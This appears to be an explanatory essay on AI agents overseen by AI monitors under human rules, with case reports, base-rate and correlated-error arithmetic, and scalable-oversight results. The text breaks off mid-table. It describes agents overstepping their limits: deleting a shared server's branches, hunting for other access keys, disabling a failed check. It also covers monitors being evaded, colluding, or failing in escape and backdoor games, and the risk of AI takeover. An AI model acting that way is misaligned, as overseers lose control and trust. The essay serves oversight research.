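# Human oversight of AI through checks and balances, and whether AI should monitor AI

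## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to watch an AI system, understand what it does, and correct or stop it. In the simplest form of oversight, a person reviews a system's output before anyone acts on it. This works poorly for AI systems that write and run software, move files and operate other programs, because they act faster than anyone can read. One proposal is that AI systems should run, check and repair other AI systems, while people set the rules, check the AI systems that do the checking, and hold the power to stop the AI systems. This is a form of checks and balances, a division of powers in which each holder can limit or stop the others.

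### One command among thousands

John Hughes describes a case adapted from an internal incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in March 2026. A programmer asked an AI system to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a codebase used for trying out changes. The system listed the branches on the team's shared server, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, though the programmer may have meant only the copies on one laptop. In similar entries, one system met a login error and searched configuration files for other access keys, and another retried a software release with a check switched off after that check had failed.

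An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Someone or something has to decide which of its commands may run, which is hard because there are many harmless commands for each dangerous one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in use inside the company. They call the figures illustrative, since the ratios vary with the task and the settings. 9,280 of the actions stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that limits what the agent can touch. The other 720 reached outside it and needed permission. Reviewing those requests at half a minute each would take a person six hours. Agents can also keep up a fast pace for days. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked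 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, 2026, an average of well over a hundred an hour.

In the Codex snapshot, a second AI system read the 720 requests, approving 713 and denying 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The second system is an *AI monitor*, a system that reviews another AI system's actions or reasoning and blocks them or raises an alert.

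Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may understand the goal but overreach, as with the deleted branches. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private one. An outsider may hijack it through instructions hidden in a web page or a file, which is called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic applies the word "misaligned" only to an agent with its own goal. For judging oversight, it is more useful to define *misalignment* broadly, as behaviour of an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intend. This definition covers the deleted branches too. It also fits how the monitor works, since the monitor blocks a dangerous command whatever the cause.

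Besides the commands, a monitor can often read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that models of the o3-mini generation commonly state their intent in plain language in this text. Anthropic nevertheless hides it from the monitor that approves commands, showing that monitor only the user's messages and the commands, so that the agent cannot sway the verdict with a persuasive justification. Reading the reasoning can reveal bad intent behind a command that looks innocent, but a monitor that checks actions can catch a harmful command even when the reasoning behind it is hidden.

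### Three roles

The case of the branches involves three separate jobs. The agent does the work, and the monitor checks it. Someone has also decided beforehand that mass deletion on a shared server needs explicit permission, and that person can switch the whole system off.

The proposal is that AI should do the work and most of the checking, including fixing the faults it finds, while people set the rules and keep the power to shut the AI down. People still do any checking the AI refers to them, such as the three requests on which Codex stopped for human input. They also keep decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Finally, people have to find out, by testing and sampling, whether the monitors work well.

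One reason to separate the monitor from the agent it checks is incentives. Trębacz and colleagues note that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission request as an obstacle. The monitor only has to decide whether a given command should run. A separate monitor is also easier to test and improve.

Even in a coding tool, the company that built the agent and the organisation that uses it share authority over the rules. Anthropic writes the fixed part of its monitor's instructions and supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as sending internal data outside and disabling logs. Customers can then change which services count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The people whose data or services the agent might damage have no part in setting the rules.

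Does such an arrangement still count as human oversight? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and intervene when a risk calls for it. The definition requires people, who may use technology to support them. The paper separates a task layer, where the AI and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, which it divides by timescale and purpose. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight; a developer who notices accuracy slipping over many patients and retrains the model, systemic oversight; and a compliance officer who enforces legal duties, compliance oversight.

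The proposal takes people out of most of the real-time work and relies on them for the rest. This can count as human oversight by the standard of Gaube and colleagues if the remaining people understand enough to see when they should act and have the means to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that without both, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

### Control, oversight and supervision by exception

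Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control* from *oversight*, which everyday usage and much regulation conflate. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight, in their narrower sense, works afterwards or through policy and governance, by detecting failures, repairing the damage, or giving people reasons to prevent the next failure. A sandbox is a form of control, as is a monitor that blocks a deletion. An engineer who reviews a week of blocked commands and rewrites a rule is doing oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only through control. For example, an alarm that summons a person cannot prevent harm if the person has no way to stop the machine.

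In these terms, the proposal gives AI nearly all the moment-to-moment control and leaves people with oversight and one means of control, the off switch. The switch's value depends on someone knowing when to use it, and much of what people know about an agent's behaviour will come from alerts and summaries that other AI systems have filtered.

Engineers have long given machines real-time control. Manheim and Homewood mention the automatic control of fuel injectors, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers can rely on it because they have completely described the system and its permitted limits. Nobody can list in advance every situation that an AI agent with a command line might meet, so either a person or another AI model has to judge the situations the rules don't cover. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that designers who use an AI model for this give up the predictability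 of a fixed rule in exchange for a reviewer that can weigh context.

If a person makes the judgement, it can take two forms. Under *approval of each action*, the agent does nothing consequential until someone agrees to it. Under *supervision by exception*, the agent proceeds and people step in when something looks wrong or when the system asks. Users of Anthropic's coding agent move from the first towards the second as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Miles McCain and colleagues found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. McCain and colleagues interpret this as a change in how users supervise, not a loss of attention, and they add that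 approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Their interpretation is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

Another weakness of approving each action is approval fatigue: people tend to stop reading what they approve. Anthropic says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts. Users rejected 3% of those requests, but 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Part of the gap must exist because most single commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Still, the figures are consistent with people having more influence over what an agent sets out to do than over each step it takes. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval with review by an AI monitor as the default on its individual and team subscriptions.

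Volume is a problem for finished work as well. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the amount of code from autonomous systems quickly outgrows thorough human oversight. OpenAI has also called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Both statements come from OpenAI, which sells coding agents. Experiments can test these claims about what people can do.

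### From autonomic computing to AI Guardians

The idea that machines should look after machines under human rules is older than today's AI. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for skilled staff to install, tune and repair. It proposed *autonomic computing*, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described systems that would configure themselves, tune their own performance, find and fix their own faults, and defend themselves against attack. An administrator would set the goals, and the system would decide how to meet them.

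The basic unit in their design pairs a managed element, such as a database or a server, with an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses the results, plans a response and carries it out, drawing on stored knowledge at each step. Kephart and Chess illustrate fault repair with an accounting system that installs an upgrade to five software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong figures in the output of three modules, and the system returns to its old version. A diagnostic program then analyses the logs and the connections between the modules, identifies which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes it. In other cases, the system would find a known patch (a software change that removes a flaw), install it and test again without human help.

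Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over authority gradually. Software would first gather information, later give advice, and only then act on minor decisions. People would still set the goals. Self-managing systems would reduce everyday human error, they wrote, but greatly magnify any mistake in the goals, and such a mistake would be hard to trace because the goals act on the system indirectly. An attacker who altered the goals would also gain far more than from tampering with an ordinary system. The present proposal inherits this problem because it too leaves people to set the goals, the task in which a mistake does the most harm.

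Thirteen years later the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni carried the idea over to AI that learns. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed "AI Guardians", oversight systems that check whether a working AI system has strayed from its guidelines and bring it back if it has. They gave three reasons why people could not do the monitoring alone:

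- A learning system goes on changing after its release, and no person can follow the changes in real time and judge whether they are legal and ethical.
- AI systems are opaque. Owners keep some of them secret, the public lacks the training to understand others, and some are so large, or the work of so many programmers, that even their makers cannot follow them.
- AI systems make many choices without human input, and may depart from their programmers' guidelines. The authors' example was automatic emergency braking, which drivers accused of stopping cars for no reason.

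Secrecy is a weaker reason than scale or constant change, because it is a legal and commercial obstacle that a court or regulator could remove without any AI. Scale and constant change are harder to remove by law, and the agents of 2026 have made them more pressing. The article divides the guardians by task.

| Guardian | Task | Example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system behaved as it did | A series of drone crashes with no known cause |
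| Auditor | Reviews decisions that a system has shaped | Software that helps choose treatment in intensive care |
| Monitor | Keeps a learning system within the law as it operates | A self-driving car that might learn speeding from other drivers |
| Enforcer | Issues warnings, and acts if people ignore them | A military contractor that hackers breach repeatedly |
| Ethics bot | Infers a person's moral preferences and guides that person's machines | A finance program that invests only in socially responsible companies |

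Etzioni and Etzioni argued that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it guards, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, yet is reliable and can be tripped by hand. The comparison suits some safeguards better than others. A breaker responds only to electric current, and the amount an appliance draws cannot be hidden from it. A sandbox with fixed limits is somewhat like this. But a monitor that must decide whether "clean up old branches" authorises a mass deletion has to interpret language and intent, and more powerful models did this better in OpenAI's tests. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much weaker a monitor can be than the agent it watches.

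Etzioni and Etzioni proposed that people guard the guardians. Every AI system, including the guardians, should have an off switch. Makers, owners and users would introduce some guardians, and courts and law enforcement would employ others. Those who build and use the technology should have final authority over its design, operation and oversight, because others will hold them responsible for it. Tying power to liability has some appeal, but this arrangement also makes the companies the final judges of their own systems and gives bystanders no say.

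A more recent exchange left a similar gap. Rahul Chandel, an engineer with a background in financial technology, argued in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) for "autonomic governance", in which software enforces legal and ethical rules on itself at machine speed. A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and that Chandel had placed the governor inside the system it governs. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and the software would only execute them, with kill switches and a requirement to pass difficult cases to a person. His reply settles who writes the rules, but not who, outside the system and its maker, confirms that the software follows them.

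### From proposal to company policy

AI companies have since adopted much of the proposal for their own defence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), published a month after the attack on Hugging Face, set out three safeguards for the company's models: monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended), and security measures that limit what models can reach. Monitoring in OpenAI's new system starts with automated detectors and can end with a call to human staff. OpenAI said it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models," reasoning that safeguards run by models can grow stronger as the models do.

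Part of this is already routine. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* (2026) that AI sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them, and that people remain responsible for the decisions with the highest impact. He advises other organisations to start with an AI that can only read and recommend while a person makes every decision, then let it close narrow classes of false alarm once people have come to trust it. This resembles the gradual handover that Kephart and Chess describe.

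OpenAI's statement is both a forecast and a plan, and the company made it just after its own models had broken through its defences. Whether the plan is sound depends on three questions. The first is whether people can do the checking themselves at the speed and volume at which agents now work. If they can, AI monitors are convenient but not necessary. The second is whether AI can do the checking, including when the system under review is as capable as the monitor or is trying to deceive it. If neither people nor AI can, the remaining options are to restrict what agents may do or to build them more slowly. The third is who may set the rules and control the off switch. Even a perfect monitor would enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones, so it would not settle this question.

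## Theoretical arguments for and against AI overseeing AI

The first argument for AI monitors is that human reviewers struggle to keep up with the speed and volume of agents' work. Checks also have to happen early, because emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests a different remedy, reducing the speed or scope of the AI's decisions until people can keep up. That would help, but it gives up much of the reason for using an agent. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the dilemma in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. People slow progress down if they check everything, but they may hand AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. Reliable AI monitors would be one way to resolve this dilemma.

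Another argument for AI monitors is that they can be more consistent than people. According to *Human-controllable AI*, people who watch a reliable system for a long time become distracted and less sensitive to signs of trouble. An AI monitor can apply the same instructions to the ten-thousandth command as to the first, and Anthropic reports that its monitor's block rate stayed flat however long a session lasted. A flat rate is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, since a monitor could miss the same kinds of problems throughout a session.

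Monitoring can also take little compute. In Anthropic's design, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict on each command that needs review, and only the commands it flags go on to a slower check with written reasoning.

Finally, checking is often easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number takes far more work than multiplying them to confirm the answer. If something similar holds for agents, a monitor can be less capable than the agent it checks. The argument works best for checks with a definite answer. It works less well for ruling out sabotage in 10,000 lines of code, because the reviewer has to examine every line and the saboteur may need only one.

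### Who monitors the monitor?

If an AI system needs a monitor, then a monitor that is itself an AI system seems to need one too. The economist Hurwicz discussed the human version of this problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The Roman poet Juvenal had asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. A second set of guards would need a third, and so on without end, so enforcement looks impossible. Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic, because people enforce many rules reasonably well, and he described several ways the chain can end.

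A chain of oversight can end with people. Hurwicz imagines corrupt law enforcers whose supervisors are also corrupt. If the supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove them, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to keep the enforcers honest. The voters don't have to be experts, but they must notice the harm and have the power to act on it. Anthropic's coding tool also ends its chain with a person. After three blocked commands in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and calls the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

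Placing a person at the end of the chain depends on the monitors below, because the person sees only what they pass on. There is still a reason to include a person, regardless of how reliable people are, because someone has to be able to decide that the specification for the work is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write, defend and attack software, notes that AI reviewers, however many there are, judge work against a specification they did not write and cannot question.

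The chain of oversight can also end with a simpler device. Hurwicz's example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, without a guard. The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it*, describes a system on the F-16 fighter that pulls the plane up when it is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot has blacked out, and then hands back control. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart for one kind of abnormal rhythm. These devices do a narrower job than the pilot or the cardiologist, and they work differently. henryaj objects that two Claude models don't differ in these ways when one reviews the other.

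Charles Yeomans, chief executive of Atombeam, argues in RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn't. Should It?* (2026) that one language model must not supervise another, because the two would share blind spots and agree on wrong answers. The article lists what a suitable supervisor would need, such as its own record of established facts and the authority to withhold an answer, but names no system that qualifies.

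Anthropic's account of its monitor's mistakes suggests why a simple device cannot handle all oversight of AI. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger, such as a command that overwrites the history of a shared codebase, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the command. A fixed rule could block all such commands, but it would also block the ones users had plainly asked for. Simple devices, like the circuit breaker to which Etzioni and Etzioni compared their AI Guardians, are therefore best for limits that should hold whatever the user wants.

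Hurwicz also describes guards who monitor each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that this arrangement is prone to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect power over the guard who watches them. He then proves that collusion can defeat even a straight chain, in which no guard monitors their own monitor, even indirectly.

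In Strulovici's model, each monitor can pay a cost to investigate the one before, and an investigation sometimes fails to find real wrongdoing. A monitor who does find it can report it for a reward, or hide it in return for a bribe. The proof follows from two conditions:

- To make bribery pointless, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the punishment that the culprit would escape. If *R* is a monitor's reward and *P* is the punishment for a false accusation, then *R* for monitor *n* + 1 must be at least *P* for monitor *n*.
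- A large reward tempts monitors to accuse without investigating. Because the next monitor may not catch a false accusation, the punishment for it must exceed the reward by some factor *G* greater than 1.

Together these give *R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ ≥ *G* · *R*ₙ, so rewards must grow at every step, without limit. If the money available is limited, no monitor anywhere in the chain investigates truthfully.

The theorem assumes monitors who care only about their own payoff and can make deals with their neighbours. An AI monitor isn't paid, and its developer can try to prevent it from communicating privately with the agent. If the monitor has no goals of its own to bargain for, the theorem doesn't apply. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, and Hurwicz had likewise relied partly on officials whose standards rule out corruption. The AI equivalent is a monitor that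 its developers have good independent reason to trust. Having AI systems check one another is therefore more promising as a defence against honest mistakes and outside hijacking than against systems that would cooperate to escape oversight.

### Do two monitors make the same mistakes?

Even when monitors have no wish to collude, adding a second one helps only if it catches what the first one misses. A short calculation gives the size of the benefit. Suppose that each of two monitors has a miss rate *p*, and that a harmful action goes through only if both miss it. Score a monitor 1 when it misses and 0 when it catches the action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) defines the correlation *r* between two AI reviewers' errors as the covariance of such scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the covariance is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), and

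P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

For two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions, the results are:

| Error correlation *r* | Both monitors miss | Second misses, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two monitors' misses nearly doubles how often both miss the same problem. At 0.5, the second monitor misses more than half of what the first missed.

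The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten, so nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training and design, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis does not cover monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies.

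They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails in different conditions. Under the formula, a monitor that misses 10% of cases and an independent one that misses 20% would both miss 2% of cases, compared with 5.5% for two monitors that each miss 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three rival companies. It suggests that these correlations come from shared training data from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so using more accurate monitors may not reduce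 the number of errors that both miss. If each monitor's miss rate *p* fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation *r* between their misses rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the joint miss rate would rise slightly, from 2.8% to 3.1%.

Programs written by different people also fail together, so shared training is not the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, so that a majority vote could override a faulty one. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers wrote versions of one program from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for everyone.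 If so, two monitors from unrelated companies may both misinterpret an ambiguous instruction such as "clean up old branches".

Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) modelled decisions by two-out-of-three vote. When the reviewers shared a corrupted observation, the vote's failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. Using reviewers from three different companies would do little to help if all three read the same false log entry. Anthropic's monitor comes from the same model family as the agent, but its restricted view gives it some protection against shared faulty evidence, since instructions hidden in a web page can hijack the agent without reaching the monitor.

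Mixing suppliers helps in part. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models lowered the correlation between failures, but gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would predict. The remaining correlation is hard to measure when failures are very rare. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes a system that treats the correlation as high, up to 1, when reviewers come from the same model family and there is no good evidence about their joint errors. This cautious rule seems right for AI monitors too.

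### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor can be accurate on each action and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% catch rate flags 9 of the 10. If it also has a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate that Anthropic measured for its own monitor on internal traffic, it flags about 4,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions. Only one alert in about 445 is true. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

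share of alerts that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one true alert, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 2,000 false ones.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made a base-rate argument about software that looks for hackers. He assumed a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software detected all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

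Axelsson expected false alarms to lead a security officer to ignore all alarms, even where there was time to investigate each one. An attacker can take advantage of this. Axelsson mentions the burglars' wisdom that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. In the example of a million actions, someone who spends half a minute on each alert needs 33 hours to read them all, and nearly all are about harmless actions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

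Recent detectors for AI agents have the same problem. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) ranks a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs are attacks, it raises 12 false alerts for each true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting a detector's sensitivity by the number of alerts a team can handle. However, a less sensitive detector misses more failures.

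Staged review is a better answer. An oversensitive filter that takes little compute checks every action, and a slower, more careful check examines only what the filter flags. On Anthropic's figures, the filter alone would wrongly flag 8.5% of harmless actions, or 85,000 in a million. The second stage reduces this to the 4,000 in the example. If a still more thorough review then dismissed 99% of those false alerts and none of the true ones, a person would receive a manageable list of about 40 false alerts and 9 true ones.

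Blocking an action only when every stage flags it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. Letting either of two monitors block an action on its own has the opposite effect, and no arrangement of the same monitors minimizes both misses and false alarms.

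Who receives the alert also matters. In Anthropic's design, a blocked command goes back to the agent with the reason for the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and takes no human time. The user hears only about repeated blocks. If false alarms occurred at random, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences. They will be more common in practice, because an agent may retry something similar, but the user still avoids nearly all of the 4,000 false alerts. However, the user never hears about an agent that attempts one harmful action and then complies. The people in charge would want to study such cases, so someone also has to sample the log of blocked commands.

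### When the agent is more capable than the monitor

The calculations so far have treated a monitor's miss rate as fixed, but it will probably rise if agents improve and the monitor does not. Researchers working on *scalable oversight*, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it, look for procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

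Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate how often such supervision would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Each model has a general score, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers assume that skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the player can do no better.

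They then fitted these lines to language models in four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead of the initial Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
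| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

Debate appears to give the best result, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A web summary of the work, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that the chance of success quickly falls towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

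These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the Guard (the overseer). When the Houdini (the model being overseen) has the advantage at equal general ability, a single step works best.

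Backdoor Code also provides some evidence on whether checking is easier than doing. The Guards started with an advantage, since even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Much of the Houdinis' difficulty lay in planting a flaw that worked while the program still passed its tests. More capable Houdinis gained ground by getting better at this, but once they had planted a working flaw, they were no better than weaker ones at deceiving the Guard.

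The percentages depend on strong assumptions. The forecast for stepwise oversight treats the steps as independent and extends the straight lines with no levelling off. It also assumes that a model that one Guard has overseen successfully can be trusted as the next Guard. In the experiments, models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier misbehaved because they were prompted to, and the planted flaws were simpler than real attacks. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that two debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. The figures are therefore little guide to how often a particular monitor will fail today. They are more useful for showing that the outcome depends on the task, and that designers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

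Even a small failure rate matters when oversight is repeated. If each round of oversight fails with probability *q*, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after *k* rounds is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With a 1% failure rate, that chance falls to about half after 69 rounds.

### Dependence on one supplier

Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a capability gap can also open between companies, which would leave no outside monitor strong enough to check the leader's AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Defenders already rely on it to find and repair software flaws fast enough, and they may later need it to detect fraud, filter propaganda and defend against military drones.

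Cotra writes that the leading companies are currently within months of one another, so one company's AI can check another's. That could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then become a much larger lead in capability. Human institutions and rival systems might both be unable to check the leader's AI, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". In the formula for joint misses, the correlation between agent and monitor would be close to its maximum, and no one could buy a more independent monitor.

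AI oversight of AI can fail even when no system is misaligned. A company could train its AI to obey its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the army or keep its best systems for its own use. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists similar routes to power, including secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A monitor with the same hidden loyalty as the agent would let through the actions it most needed to stop.

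One way to protect against a single dominant AI company is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a close race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe and controllable, which may increase the risk that AI systems escape control altogether. Competing companies may also fail to provide independent checks, since they train their systems in broadly similar ways. Cotra warns that misaligned AI systems in opposing armies might cooperate against both governments, which would be collusion between monitors on a much larger scale.

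The argument's weight depends on how fast a leading company could pull away, and Cotra presents a rapid lead as a good possibility but not a certainty. She favours two other measures. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would end exclusive access and let outsiders study the strongest system. But a customer who used the purchased model to check its maker's agents would still have a monitor with the same blind spots and perhaps the same loyalties. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing that training. Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both. To do that without taking the company's word, the third party would need access to the company's training process, and independent tools for examining the models.

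## Experiments on human reviewers of AI

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that when automatic control takes over the routine work in an industrial plant, the operator keeps two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both become harder the better the system works. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has only watched may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

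When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job, but asked who would notice a faulty one. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

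People who approve an agent's commands have some of the same problems, since dangerous commands are rare and the agent may know the codebase better than they do. But an approval prompt stops the work until someone answers, so it is harder to ignore than a quiet control panel. Experiments can show whether people read the commands they approve.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

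The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all 560 assessments. That total includes cases in which the AI was right, so the rate would be higher among cases in which it was wrong. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

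### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Before Anthropic made its AI monitor the default in August 2026, it compared the monitor with people in a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

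The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the AI monitor blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reports that the monitor alone caught 800 and the tester alone caught 6, so both caught 137 and both missed about 110.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
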